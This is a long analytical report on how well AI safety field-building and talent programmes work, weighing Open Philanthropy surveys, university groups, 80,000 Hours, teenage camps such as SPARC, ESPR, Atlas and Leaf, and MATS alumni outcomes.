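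Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but most of the credit went to a few. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose estimates that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all credit given to groups. Their share of impact points was 44%, or 53% when weighted. Groups at the other eleven universities in Rose's top 15 received only 12%, or 8% when weighted. However, the groups at the four leading universities were older, and some of the other universities had no group until 2016 or later.

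The respondents also had unusual educations. Of the 217, 61% had studied at a top-15 university at some point. Rose reports that 44% had been undergraduates at one, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism community.

About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. MIT supplied about twice as many respondents per student, yet its group was among the eleven that shared 12% of the credit. Perhaps able MIT students entered the field without much help from a group, though Rose may also be right in suggesting that a group there could have had much more impact.

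The results on age give some support to teenage talent searches. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% had done so by 18. When asked what age would have been best, they answered 16 on average. Many said they wished they had known about these ideas before university, because it would have changed what they studied. Only five would have preferred to hear about them later.

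Rose took these answers as a meaningful point in favour of high-school outreach, though he warned that people may misremember how receptive they used to be. The team also asked only people who had come to like the ideas, which left out anyone who heard of them at 16 and was put off. Most respondents first heard of the ideas after 18, so not hearing of them earlier didn't keep those people from promising careers.

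Many introductions happened without a programme. A friend, partner or other personal contact played some part in 36% of first encounters, and no one person introduced more than two respondents.

### The 2023 counts

The second survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at AI research, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each named the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, without choosing from a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

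The respondents then chose their top four from a long list of named items. Lightcone's appeal gives some of these prompted results, rounded to the nearest five.

| Influence | Unprompted mentions | Prompted mentions |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
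| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky's writing | 12 | 40 |

Respondents mention university groups most often when answering unprompted, and 80,000 Hours most often, by a wide margin, when prompted with a list. Open Philanthropy gets more than four times as many mentions when it is listed. The pattern was the same in 2020, when Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the prompted measures and 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones.

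Rose examined the answers of 50 of the 2020 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one organisation, work or meeting place among the top factors in their lives, but chose a different one over it when they saw the list. He suspects that people asked "did this organization help you?" sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. A list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten. He thinks the prompted answers deserve more suspicion, for the same reason that leading questions do, but he doesn't claim to know whether the prompted or unprompted answers are more accurate.

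A funder comparing strategies can most safely conclude that university groups and 80,000 Hours both matter a lot, and that which one ranks higher depends on the question. Neither is a talent search, although 80,000 Hours selects people for its advice calls and headhunting.

The selective programmes got far fewer unprompted mentions. ESPR had 7, and Redwood Research's two technical bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX, had 7 combined. MATS (then called SERI MATS) and the Atlas Fellowship had 6 each, while the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an early open course, had 5. At most 13 of the 329 respondents (4%) named either of the two programmes for teenagers, ESPR and Atlas. The publicly available writings of Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander had 101 mentions in total.

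The counts for the small programmes are too low to rank them. If mentions are independent and rare, a count of 6 is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 13, so ESPR's lead of two mentions over the online course could easily be chance.

The limit of four answers also disadvantages programmes that people reach late. Kidd ranked seven influences for Bergal, placing the MATS reading group fifth and the MATS research phase last, although he says the reading group led to the research that "kicked off my career". If he had answered the survey in the same way, he wouldn't have mentioned MATS.

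### Mentions per participant

Raw counts of mentions are closer to a programme's total yield, so they favour big programmes. Dividing mentions by participants gives something closer to a hit rate, but most of the participant numbers below are assumptions.

The Atlas figure is the 111 fellows that Atlas reported for 2022. For ESPR, the table assumes seven camps of 30 people. It assumes 100 participants each for MATS and for the two bootcamps, and 2,000 for the online course. For university groups, it assumes 100 groups with 100 members each over the period. For 80,000 Hours, it uses the 350,000 newsletter subscribers the organization reported in December 2023, although many people use its website or advice calls without subscribing.

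| Programme | Unprompted mentions | Participants | Mentions per 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 | 100 (assumed) | 7 |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 100 (assumed) | 6 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 111 | 5.4 |
| ESPR | 7 | 210 (assumed) | 3.3 |
| University groups | 82 | 10,000 (assumed) | 0.8 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2,000 (assumed) | 0.25 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 350,000 subscribers | 0.02 |

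University groups fall from first place to fifth, and 80,000 Hours falls from second to last. The gap between selective and open programmes would remain even if the assumptions were far off. To match Atlas's rate, the online course would need to have had only 93 participants, and the university groups only about 1,500 members in total, or 15 per group. The order of the top four means very little, because a slightly different head count or two more mentions would change it.

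On these assumptions, Atlas has about seven times as many mentions per participant as the university groups. Part of this gap will be a selection effect. The rates also leave out cost, and if Atlas spent seven times as much on each person, the two would cost the same per mention.

Some of the people who credit a programme may have been staff rather than participants. Aric Floyd, for example, taught at Atlas and met a colleague there who later brought him on to make videos for 80,000 Hours. Someone with his history could well have named Atlas in the survey. The first Atlas fellows had finished the summer programme only months before 2023 and were mostly still teenagers, so several of the six mentions could plausibly have come from staff. If so, Atlas's rate reflects the value of teaching at a camp more than the camp's choice of students.

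Lightcone instead divided prompted mentions by rough budgets, which gave 80,000 Hours 6.4 mentions per million dollars, university groups a little over 5 and Lightcone itself 6.8. Lightcone called this "an abuse of numbers", and it had an obvious interest in the result. The calculation suggests that these very different broad channels were about equally good value, but it leaves out the teenage camps.

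### The people nobody asked

Both surveys went to people who were already working in the field or seemed likely to. They can show what share of successful people credit a programme, but a funder wants to know what share of a programme's participants succeed because of it. Measuring that would have required following up everyone who took part. Rose himself describes the 2020 data as primarily about success stories, with very little on people who set out towards this work and then turned away.

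Because these surveys leave out people who never joined the field, they can hide a program's harm as well as its failure. Suppose two courses each teach 1,000 people, and 20 graduates of each join the field, credit the course and wouldn't have joined without it. The first course also puts off 30 people who would otherwise have joined, while the second puts off nobody. A survey of people in the field would show the same result for both courses, even though the first left the field 10 people smaller than it would have been without the course.

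Rose also asked about harm, and negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items, but the survey missed people whom an influence had driven away completely. Respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, even when those items had done a lot of good overall. This could matter for teenage talent searches because ESPR and SPARC both have "rationality" in their names, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish separate ratings for either camp.

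Surveys of people in the field miss those who were put off or drifted away, and it is hard to say whether this omission favours broad programmes or talent searches more. A broad programme gives thousands of people their first impression of the field, and a bad impression could put many of them off. A talent search spends heavily on each participant, so each one who drifts away is an expensive failure that the surveys miss.

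### The funder's part in the results

Open Philanthropy funded many of the programmes it asked about, and respondents knew who was asking. In 2020 it could also see who gave each answer. Some advisers who proposed respondents worked at organisations listed in the questionnaire, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on it before it was sent out.

In 2023 the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building work. This could affect the counts for small programmes more than any other factor. If a fellowship supplied the names of ten alumni and half of them credited it, it would gain five mentions, as many as the online course received in total. Bergal acknowledges these problems and says her team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data, but the published counts are unadjusted.

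In its 2023 appeal for $1.2 million, 80,000 Hours cited its high ranks in the 2020 survey, and Lightcone later cited its own. Programmes with poor scores had no reason to publish them, so the published figures probably over-represent programmes that scored well.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives some independent evidence that broad channels such as 80,000 Hours and local groups matter. It was open to the whole effective altruism community and had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey of the same year. Asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, respondents most often chose personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups. But most of them had come for causes other than AI safety, such as global poverty, as GiveWell's high place reflects, so their answers may not apply to AI safety researchers.

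### How old the evidence is

Most of the influences recorded in the 2020 survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, and the 2023 survey mainly covers 2020 to 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* still cites the 2023 survey as evidence that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. But when the team collected those answers, MATS was little more than a year old, and Atlas was newer.

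The delay is partly unavoidable. In 2020, respondents had typically taken two to four years from first hearing the ideas to being noticed by the advisers. If that still holds, a survey in late 2026 would mostly include people who discovered the field between 2022 and 2024, and Atlas's first fellows would only now be old enough to appear in significant numbers.

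## Programmes that search for talented teenagers

Few people in the 2023 survey credited a camp for gifted teenagers, but these camps have had few attendees. A fairer test would measure what share of each camp's attendees went into AI safety. None of the camps seems to have published the numbers for this, though rough totals are possible for most of them.

### SPARC and its teachers

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang founded SPARC in 2012, according to Davey. Critch and Salamon also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Zhang, a mathematician, still directs the camp. Critch notes in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* that Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang were doctoral students who had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

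In *SPARC*, Christiano (2017) explained the reasoning behind the camp in a few slides. The 30 students were already very good at quantitative thinking. Over 12 days, the staff encouraged them to think just as rigorously about many other subjects, which might give them a head start of several years. Christiano thought the staff could identify teenagers with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers", and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial.

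A donor to AI safety needs the camp to find talented students and some of them to switch to AI safety. Teenagers who do well in national maths competitions plausibly have a good chance of becoming researchers. But even if the camp judges every student's talent correctly, they could all go into pure mathematics or finance.

SPARC has never pushed its students very hard towards AI safety. One former student writes in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR started the camp to interest maths students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus later broadened. In 2016 and 2017 it offered more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, but Zhang told Davey that the staff didn't press students towards AI or effective altruism. In 2026, people who have worked at MATS and BlueDot taught its AI safety classes, and a former Jane Street trader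 taught one on markets. SPARC had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms that year and was looking for other donors so that it wouldn't depend on those firms.

The camp's best-known people are its teachers. Besides Christiano and Steinhardt, they include John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who taught a class on optimisation. A donor who counted Christiano and Steinhardt as products of SPARC would be crediting it with two influential researchers who were teachers there rather than students.

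Their involvement does show that able researchers thought the camp was worth their time. But one goal of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, was to hire someone to handle logistics so that Steinhardt and Christiano could get back to other work.

SPARC has run every year since 2012, for a total of 15 camps. At 30 students per camp, that is about 450 places, or 525 at Davey's upper figure of 35. The number of individuals is a little lower because some students came twice. Evan Chen, for example, attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he estimates that he picked up at the camp "maybe 1/4 of the life skills" he regularly uses.

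Public accounts name very few other students. Davey mentions Ofer Grossman, who joined the camp's staff, and some unnamed alumni who founded AlphaSheets, a spreadsheet company for finance. SPARC's descriptions refer to researchers and company founders without naming them. None of these accounts identifies a student who became an AI safety researcher, so the documented number is zero out of about 450.

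The true figure is almost certainly higher. SPARC received credit in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, although some of that credit may have come from teachers. Buck Shlegeris wrote the same year that he knew "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni working directly on the problems effective altruists consider most important, but he didn't say how many worked on AI.

Open Philanthropy funded SPARC for most of this period, following its first grant with $560,000 in 2018 and $700,000 in 2022 (Good Ventures, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* and *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*). In August 2024 it gave a final $180,000, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* calls an "exit grant" without giving a reason. Open Philanthropy may have been disappointed, or it may have expected other sponsors to take over.

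### ESPR and its one clear success

In 2016 CFAR ran an eight-day pilot of a European version of SPARC, for which Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*. The camp became ESPR the following year. In 2019 Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, became its director and moved its operations to Czechia. His organisation, FABRIC, now runs several camps a year in Europe and Asia.

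ESPR's *FAQ* puts the alumni of all these camps at almost 400, most of them still at university or younger. ESPR alone would account for roughly 270 places if each of its nine editions took 30 students.

Neel Nanda, who attended as a teenager and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, is the only documented alumnus who clearly meets the test for influence. ESPR also lists him as an instructor, along with Stag Lynn, who was a student in 2016, taught at the camp for the next five years and now does independent research on human behaviour. In 2020 someone reported that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had attended one of the teenage programmes, without naming them.

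One influential researcher among 400 alumni is a rate of 0.25%, but most of those alumni have not yet had time to lead anything. The camps of 2016 to 2018 had perhaps 100 students in total, which would make the rate for those years 1%. That figure is very uncertain, because one success in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,000 to one in 18. Nanda is also easy to find because he became well known, and nobody has published a search of the attendance lists for less famous alumni.

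### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship had far more money. By July 2022 it had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Pablo's *Atlas Fellowship*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy later added $1.8 million.

That summer Atlas brought 111 fellows from 18 countries to Berkeley. Its staff looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to seek out ideas that challenged the applicant's opinions. Olympiad medals and high test scores counted as signs of ability, but applicants without them could show it by solving the problems on the form. One of these problems concerned four people:

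- Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's.
- Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows about Carmen.
- Is anyone who has the gene analysing someone who doesn't?

The answer is yes. If Carmen lacks the gene, then Brett, who has it, is analysing someone without it. If Carmen has it, she is analysing Darius, who lacks it. Many people will say there isn't enough information, so the question identifies applicants who work through both cases, but it doesn't measure whether they will care about AI safety at 25.

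For 2023, Atlas offered up to 100 fellows a $10,000 scholarship and an 11-day programme with a special focus on AI. In November it closed. Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a letter from its co-founder to fellows, parents and supporters, gives three reasons:

- He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, and the funding was no longer likely to support that.
- The programme had helped exceptional young people to take on ambitious projects, but "we succeeded to a lesser degree than I initially hoped".
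- AI was advancing rapidly, and he and other staff thought they would do more good by working on its safety themselves.

The letter doesn't mention FTX, but the exchange had collapsed a year earlier, which shut down one of the programme's two main funders. Atlas might therefore have closed, or at least stayed small, even if its results had been excellent.

The co-founder's disappointment is still evidence against the programme, especially as he had good reason to describe its results favourably. But he didn't publish the evaluation behind his judgment, and the first fellows had finished only about 17 months earlier. By then he could have known how they spent their scholarships, what they were studying and whether they had stayed in touch, but not how many would become good researchers. The most relevant result on Atlas's website was that a 2022 fellow had helped draft a proposal for an international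 agency to verify AI agreements, as part of a report for the UN's disaster risk office.

His third reason is more of a problem for talent searches in general. The staff of a well-funded search had met its students and decided that working on AI safety themselves would matter more than finding another hundred such students. This reverses the multiplier argument, and their judgement depends on how soon they expected powerful AI and how employable they were.

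### Leaf and Non-Trivial

Leaf, which began in Britain, supports able teenagers who want to work out how to do the most good. It started with small residential courses. For the first, in 2021, the organisers contacted about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. The 2022 course drew 174 applicants. It identified some promising students and seemed to change their views about which problems matter most, but their longer-term engagement was disappointing, and some appeared to find the ideas overwhelming.

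In 2023 Leaf received 755 applications for a residential programme called the Changemakers Fellowship, and it tested the results much more carefully. Three months later it compared the students it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between the two groups. The rejected students' outcomes give some idea of what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, which a satisfaction survey can't show.

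The fellowship had some positive effects, but seemingly too few to justify its cost. Leaf's managing director guessed it was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 course, despite better applicants and more preparation, and he put residential programmes aside indefinitely.

Almost no one else in the field has published even an outline of such a comparison. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes, mostly for university students and professionals, and found no published comparison group for any of them. Leaf's study is also limited, because a teenager's plans after three months are a weak guide to their career. An early influence can take years to show, and Nanda's time at ESPR would probably have looked unimportant three months later.

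Leaf's online courses were more cost-effective than the Changemakers fellowship. Students on a history course in late 2023 changed their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers fellows had. Some of the most promising fellows had already taken a cheaper online programme, either Leaf's or one run by Non-Trivial, a similar organisation, and had gained about as much from it as from the fellowship. In early 2024 three online courses attracted 1,563 applications, helped by a former student's TikTok video with 100,000 views.

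Leaf and Non-Trivial now share a legal entity and a director, and they have grown well beyond the size of a camp.

| 2026 programme | Applicants | Accepted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, winter | 3,901 | 11.2% | 320 |
| Leaf, summer | 3,580 | 13.5% | 364 |
| Non-Trivial, Research Foundations | 3,823 | 13.9% | 417 |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship | | 137 students | 125 |

An online talent search can find hundreds of people a year. The Leaf courses and the Non-Trivial Fellowship together graduated 809 students in 2026, more than SPARC has admitted in 15 years. They are still selective, since Leaf accepts only about one applicant in eight. Half of the students accepted to Research Foundations scored near or above the 99.9th percentile for adults on a puzzle test.

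The two organisations have traced more than 500 recent alumni. More than 40 alumni have been staff, organisers or fellows at AI safety or effective altruism organisations, including MATS and Redwood Research. If all 40 are among the 500, that is about 8%. The share in AI safety must be lower, because the list also includes charities such as Giving What We Can and general effective altruism groups at universities. The share may be lower still among all alumni, since successful ones are easier to trace. This is still a promising start for people who were at school a few years ago.

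### The argument over school outreach

When Atlas began, many effective altruists thought that recruiting at schools didn't work. Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued that they were relying on the wrong evidence. The failed attempts, such as Students for High-Impact Charity, were short and selected their audiences by little except age. He expected the same methods to fail with university students. If someone picked a few hundred undergraduates at random and gave the most interested a few hours of talks, he thought few would change careers.

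The successful university groups chose from thousands of students that selective universities had already screened, and worked with them for much longer. SPARC and ESPR were the nearest equivalents for teenagers, so Shlegeris thought a donor should judge teenage outreach by those camps.

This seems right. The failures show that a brief talk to an ordinary class achieves little, which is almost no evidence about ten days with 30 olympiad students. But discounting them doesn't show that the camps work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that he could point to many great people who had come through university groups but had seen no comparable data from SPARC. He thought more school outreach was worth trying as an experiment.

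Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about Students for High-Impact Charity, worried that a student who becomes interested at a camp at 17 then has four years of university in which to lose interest, whereas a final-year undergraduate can apply for a job straight away. Hurford also suspected that good pupils are skilled at pleasing adults, so they may enthusiastically endorse ideas they don't hold strongly. If so, a camp's feedback forms will make it look better than it is. A strong university group could keep some of these students involved, but the camp's success would then depend partly on the broad pipeline.

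Two people guessed how often these programmes succeed, but they measured success differently. One couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the EU who had attended SPARC, its European version or Students for High-Impact Charity and now worked full-time in effective altruism, and suggested a success rate below 1%. Even the earliest European students were only about 20 to 23 at the time, however. The other person judged participants' promise rather than their current jobs. After looking at the results of similar programmes, they were excited about the career paths of one in three participants, but admitted having an incentive to be optimistic. The two guesses are compatible, but neither is much use for deciding on a grant.

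The participants also disagreed about whether younger recruits become more committed. At a small workshop that Shlegeris ran for people newly interested in the long-term future, about two thirds had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. In the 2019 EA Survey of the wider community, fewer than 5% had. Among Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents, whom advisers had picked for their promise, 27% had heard of it by the age of 18.

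So the more carefully chosen groups had a larger share of members who had started early. Early contact may have made them better, or bright and curious teenagers may simply come across unusual ideas sooner. The survey's measure of engagement gives no reason to prefer recruiting teenagers, since it peaked among people who had first got involved at 20, and those who had started at 17 were about as engaged as those who had started at 22 or 23.

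Shlegeris calculated that if work done a year later is worth 10% less, a student recruited four years before starting university is worth about 66% (0.9⁴) as much as one recruited at the start. He thought that recruiting teenagers might well be about 35% cheaper, which would make up for the difference. The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon might discount by 30% a year, which would make the younger student worth only 24% (0.7⁴) as much. Recruiting a teenager would then have to cost about a quarter as much, or teenagers would have to turn out far better.

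### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

Shlegeris mentioned the risk of abuse in a single line at the end of his post. One commenter replied that it deserved much more than that, given ESPR's record.

CFAR, which helped run ESPR in 2017, has said that it let a man assist at the camp although many of its staff felt he was sometimes manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. By its account, he invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival, and persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. In September 2018, several people publicly accused the man of seriously abusing partners, and CFAR found the accusations credible.

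CFAR believes that no student at the camp came to harm, and the student who received the invitation agrees. But CFAR called the decision to let him help an obvious error. It had spent little time vetting volunteers and had no procedures that would still work if someone manipulated the staff. It never had him back at a youth programme, but it still allowed him at some other events until he was publicly accused. Afterwards it told ESPR's students and their parents, and made it easier for staff to veto an invitation.

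ESPR has since become independent of CFAR. It says that it trains its staff, some of whom have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention, and that a team member meets every minor at the airport.

Putting teenagers in a house far from home with impressive adults who want to change how they think is part of what makes these camps attractive, but it also creates part of the risk. One former ESPR student, who first went at 17 and found it hugely valuable, knew others who had quite negative experiences, mostly with its teaching on rationality. A serious incident could also damage a field that depends on the trust of universities and governments. Online programmes avoid some of the physical risk, and Non-Trivial had no reports of harm on its 2026 feedback forms, but these programmes still have to supervise adults who talk to children.

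### How long the results take

A student who attends a camp at 17 will usually finish a first degree at 21 or 22 and may then need a year or two of internships or a fellowship, so six years is a reasonable time to wait before checking whether she works in AI safety. Ten years seems fair for judging her influence, which takes longer to develop. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research about eight years after he started university, though Nanda became influential sooner.

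| Programme | First students | Judge entry into the field from | Judge influence from | Students past the ten-year mark in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | About 150 |
| ESPR | 2016 | 2022 | 2026 | About 30 |
| Leaf | 2021 | 2027 | 2031 | None |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2022 | 2028 | 2032 | None |

These dates are only for the first students, and a programme needs several years of students before its hit rate is informative. The big Leaf and Non-Trivial classes of 2026 won't reach the ten-year mark until 2036. Funders will have to make decisions about these programmes based on earlier signs, such as whether alumni join university groups or win research fellowships.

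SPARC is the exception. Its students from 2012 to 2016 are now mostly in their late twenties or early thirties, and a funder could ask the camp for their names and look up what they do. As Thomas-Walters points out about other programmes, jobs and publications are largely public, so this wouldn't require a survey. Finding no influential AI safety researchers would also be informative, because if 2% of SPARC students had become influential in the field, the chance of finding none among 150 would be only about 5%.

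## Research fellowships: SERI, MATS and similar programmes

A funder can judge research fellowships much sooner than camps for teenagers, because the fellows are older. The median MATS fellow is 27, and many alumni look for work in AI safety within months of finishing. MATS also publishes more about its alumni than any of the camps do, although much of the information comes from people who chose to answer a survey.

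### From five nominees to 120 fellows

MATS began as SERI MATS, a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Its founders were full-time students who ran it on the side, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Ryan Kidd names them as Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

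The MATS pilot, around the end of 2021, had no open applications. About five people did the research phase, all nominees from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, the open course that grew into BlueDot Impact. The first cohort was therefore a small talent search among people who had taken a broad course, and the founders could choose from candidates who had already been taught and observed.

Kidd was one of the five. During the research phase he sent an organiser a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop left shortly afterwards. Kidd has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022, and recruiting him may well have been the pilot's most consequential result.

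In summer 2023, 461 people applied to MATS and 60 reached the research phase, under 15 mentors. The following winter it took 63 of 429 applicants. Its cohorts took three years to double from 60 to 120, although Kidd says that MATS has doubled in size every year. The number of mentors, which limits how many fellows MATS can take, rose much faster, from 15 to about 100. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

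### What a fellow receives

The main programme now lasts about three months, in Berkeley or London. Fellows get a mentor, housing, an office and a computing budget of up to $12,000, though they must justify their spending and most use far less. Grants from a third party pay their stipends, so they are not employees of MATS. About three quarters continue for another six months, or sometimes a year. According to The Cognitive Revolution interview, much of the best follow-up research came from this extension.

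In a MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. If peers matter that much, each fellow benefits partly from how MATS selects the others, so a programme with the same mentors but weaker selection might help even its strongest participants less.

Many fellows were already close to the field. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked them what they would most likely have done that winter without it. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent research without a mentor on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Another 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 21% expected to work at a technology company on something else. For the first two groups, the programme's effect was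 to make their research better or faster.

Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a city with many AI safety researchers and hopes to find a mentor there. He adds that MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants and turning away many proficient researchers and engineers who had no better option. This supports the idea that MATS provides something scarce. It also suggests that some rejected applicants would have done nearly as well as the fellows. If so, had any one fellow not applied, someone else would have taken the place and had a good part of the same success.

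### The 2024 survey and the people who didn't answer

The first four MATS programmes ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early and mid-2024, 72 of the participants (46%) told MATS what they were doing. Of these 72, 78% were working on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently.

The 72 people who answered were 46% of the total, so there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't answer. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. The table shows the share under more pessimistic assumptions.

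| If the 85 who didn't answer were doing alignment work at... | Share of all 157 in alignment work | Share in an alignment job or internship |
|---|---|---|
| The same rate as those who answered | 78% | 49% |
| Half that rate | 57% | 35% |
| A rate of zero | 36% | 22% |

The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because busy people with good safety jobs ignore surveys too. If more than about 27% of the missing 85 were in alignment work, then a majority of all alumni were too. That seems very likely, since they had recently passed a demanding selection process and spent months on the subject. A funder could reasonably believe the true share was 60% or 70%, but the 78% figure is not a measurement of the whole group.

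The 29% figure for independent work is hard to interpret because it includes some people who had grants and were doing well, and others who were probably between jobs and would have preferred a salary. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to try again.

The survey also found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written, so the 68% figure is weak evidence of how many had passed peer review. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. These are guesses by people who mostly liked the programme, and the 78% includes those who answered only "possibly".

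MATS also asked about harm, and a few people reported some. One thought he would have become a better engineer if he had stayed in his old job. Another described the experience as slightly negative overall because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. Anyone who felt this strongly is more likely to be among the 85.

### The 2025 survey and the latest totals

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It broke down 106 of these by the respondent's latest cohort, listing the main programme and the extension separately. The table combines the two.

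| Programme | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference | Received funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |

Fellows in the last row had only just finished the main programme or were still in the extension, so the drop is not evidence of decline. The samples in the early rows are very small. The table includes only 10 of the 63 fellows from winter 2023–24, and all 10 had published. When MATS followed up that cohort's extension scholars in late 2024, about 75% had published something. The 10 in the table had had more time to publish, but keen alumni were probably also more likely to respond. MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people,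 and treats the results as an upper bound.

The employment figures are less usable because they can't all describe people's current jobs. The breakdown by cohort lists between 83% and 100% of respondents as working for an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying summary gives 50–80% or more. The same breakdown lists 94% of the summer 2025 cohort at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

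Respondents also chose the ways MATS had helped them. Research or technical skill had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three mostly help people get hired. If MATS only helps its alumni win jobs over equally good outsiders, the field doesn't gain. But if employers would otherwise leave posts empty because they can't tell who is good, a trusted reference adds a researcher. Kidd says hiring managers have money but find it extremely hard to fill posts, which favours the second interpretation.

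By June 2026, MATS had trained more than 500 researchers, who had co-written over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations (MATS, 2026). MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. This wording is safer to use than Kidd's from January, which applied the 80% figure to all 446 alumni and described the jobs as permanent. Kidd then added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants.

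After the 2024 survey, a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies. MATS replied that it was separately looking up where each person had ended up, since this was usually public. If the 80% figure comes from such a search, non-response is much less of a problem, and it is better evidence than either survey.

### From employment to influence

A fellowship could place nearly all its alumni in jobs without producing one influential researcher. Kidd's own description of the labour market helps to explain this. MATS interviewed 31 research leads and hiring managers and sorted the people they needed into three types:

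- Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI safety into new lines of experiment. They often found organisations.
- Iterators develop an existing line of research by running experiments.
- Amplifiers manage people and projects, so that a research team can grow.

Employers mostly want iterators, though Kidd expects demand for amplifiers to grow as AI takes over more of the coding. Employers seldom advertise for connectors, because anyone good at that work is already well known. MATS's employment rate therefore mostly reflects the hiring of iterators, whereas people judged influential for founding organisations or opening research areas are mostly connectors.

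Respondents to the 2024 survey had founded at least four research organisations. MATS asked what would have happened without the programme.

| Organisation | Alumni's view of what would have happened without MATS |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It would not exist |
| Timaeus | Something like its research agenda would probably have appeared, more than a year later |
| Cadenza Labs | Probably no version of it would exist |
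| PRISM Eval | Possibly no version of it; otherwise later and much worse |

Kidd also names Paul Riechers of Simplex, which does interpretability research, and thinks dozens of alumni have worked as connectors. Other alumni have had a visible effect without founding anything. One was the lead author of a forecast of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025. Another, at the company AE Studio, came up with self-other overlap, a proposed way to make models less deceptive. Whether these people count as influential depends on how much others take up their work.

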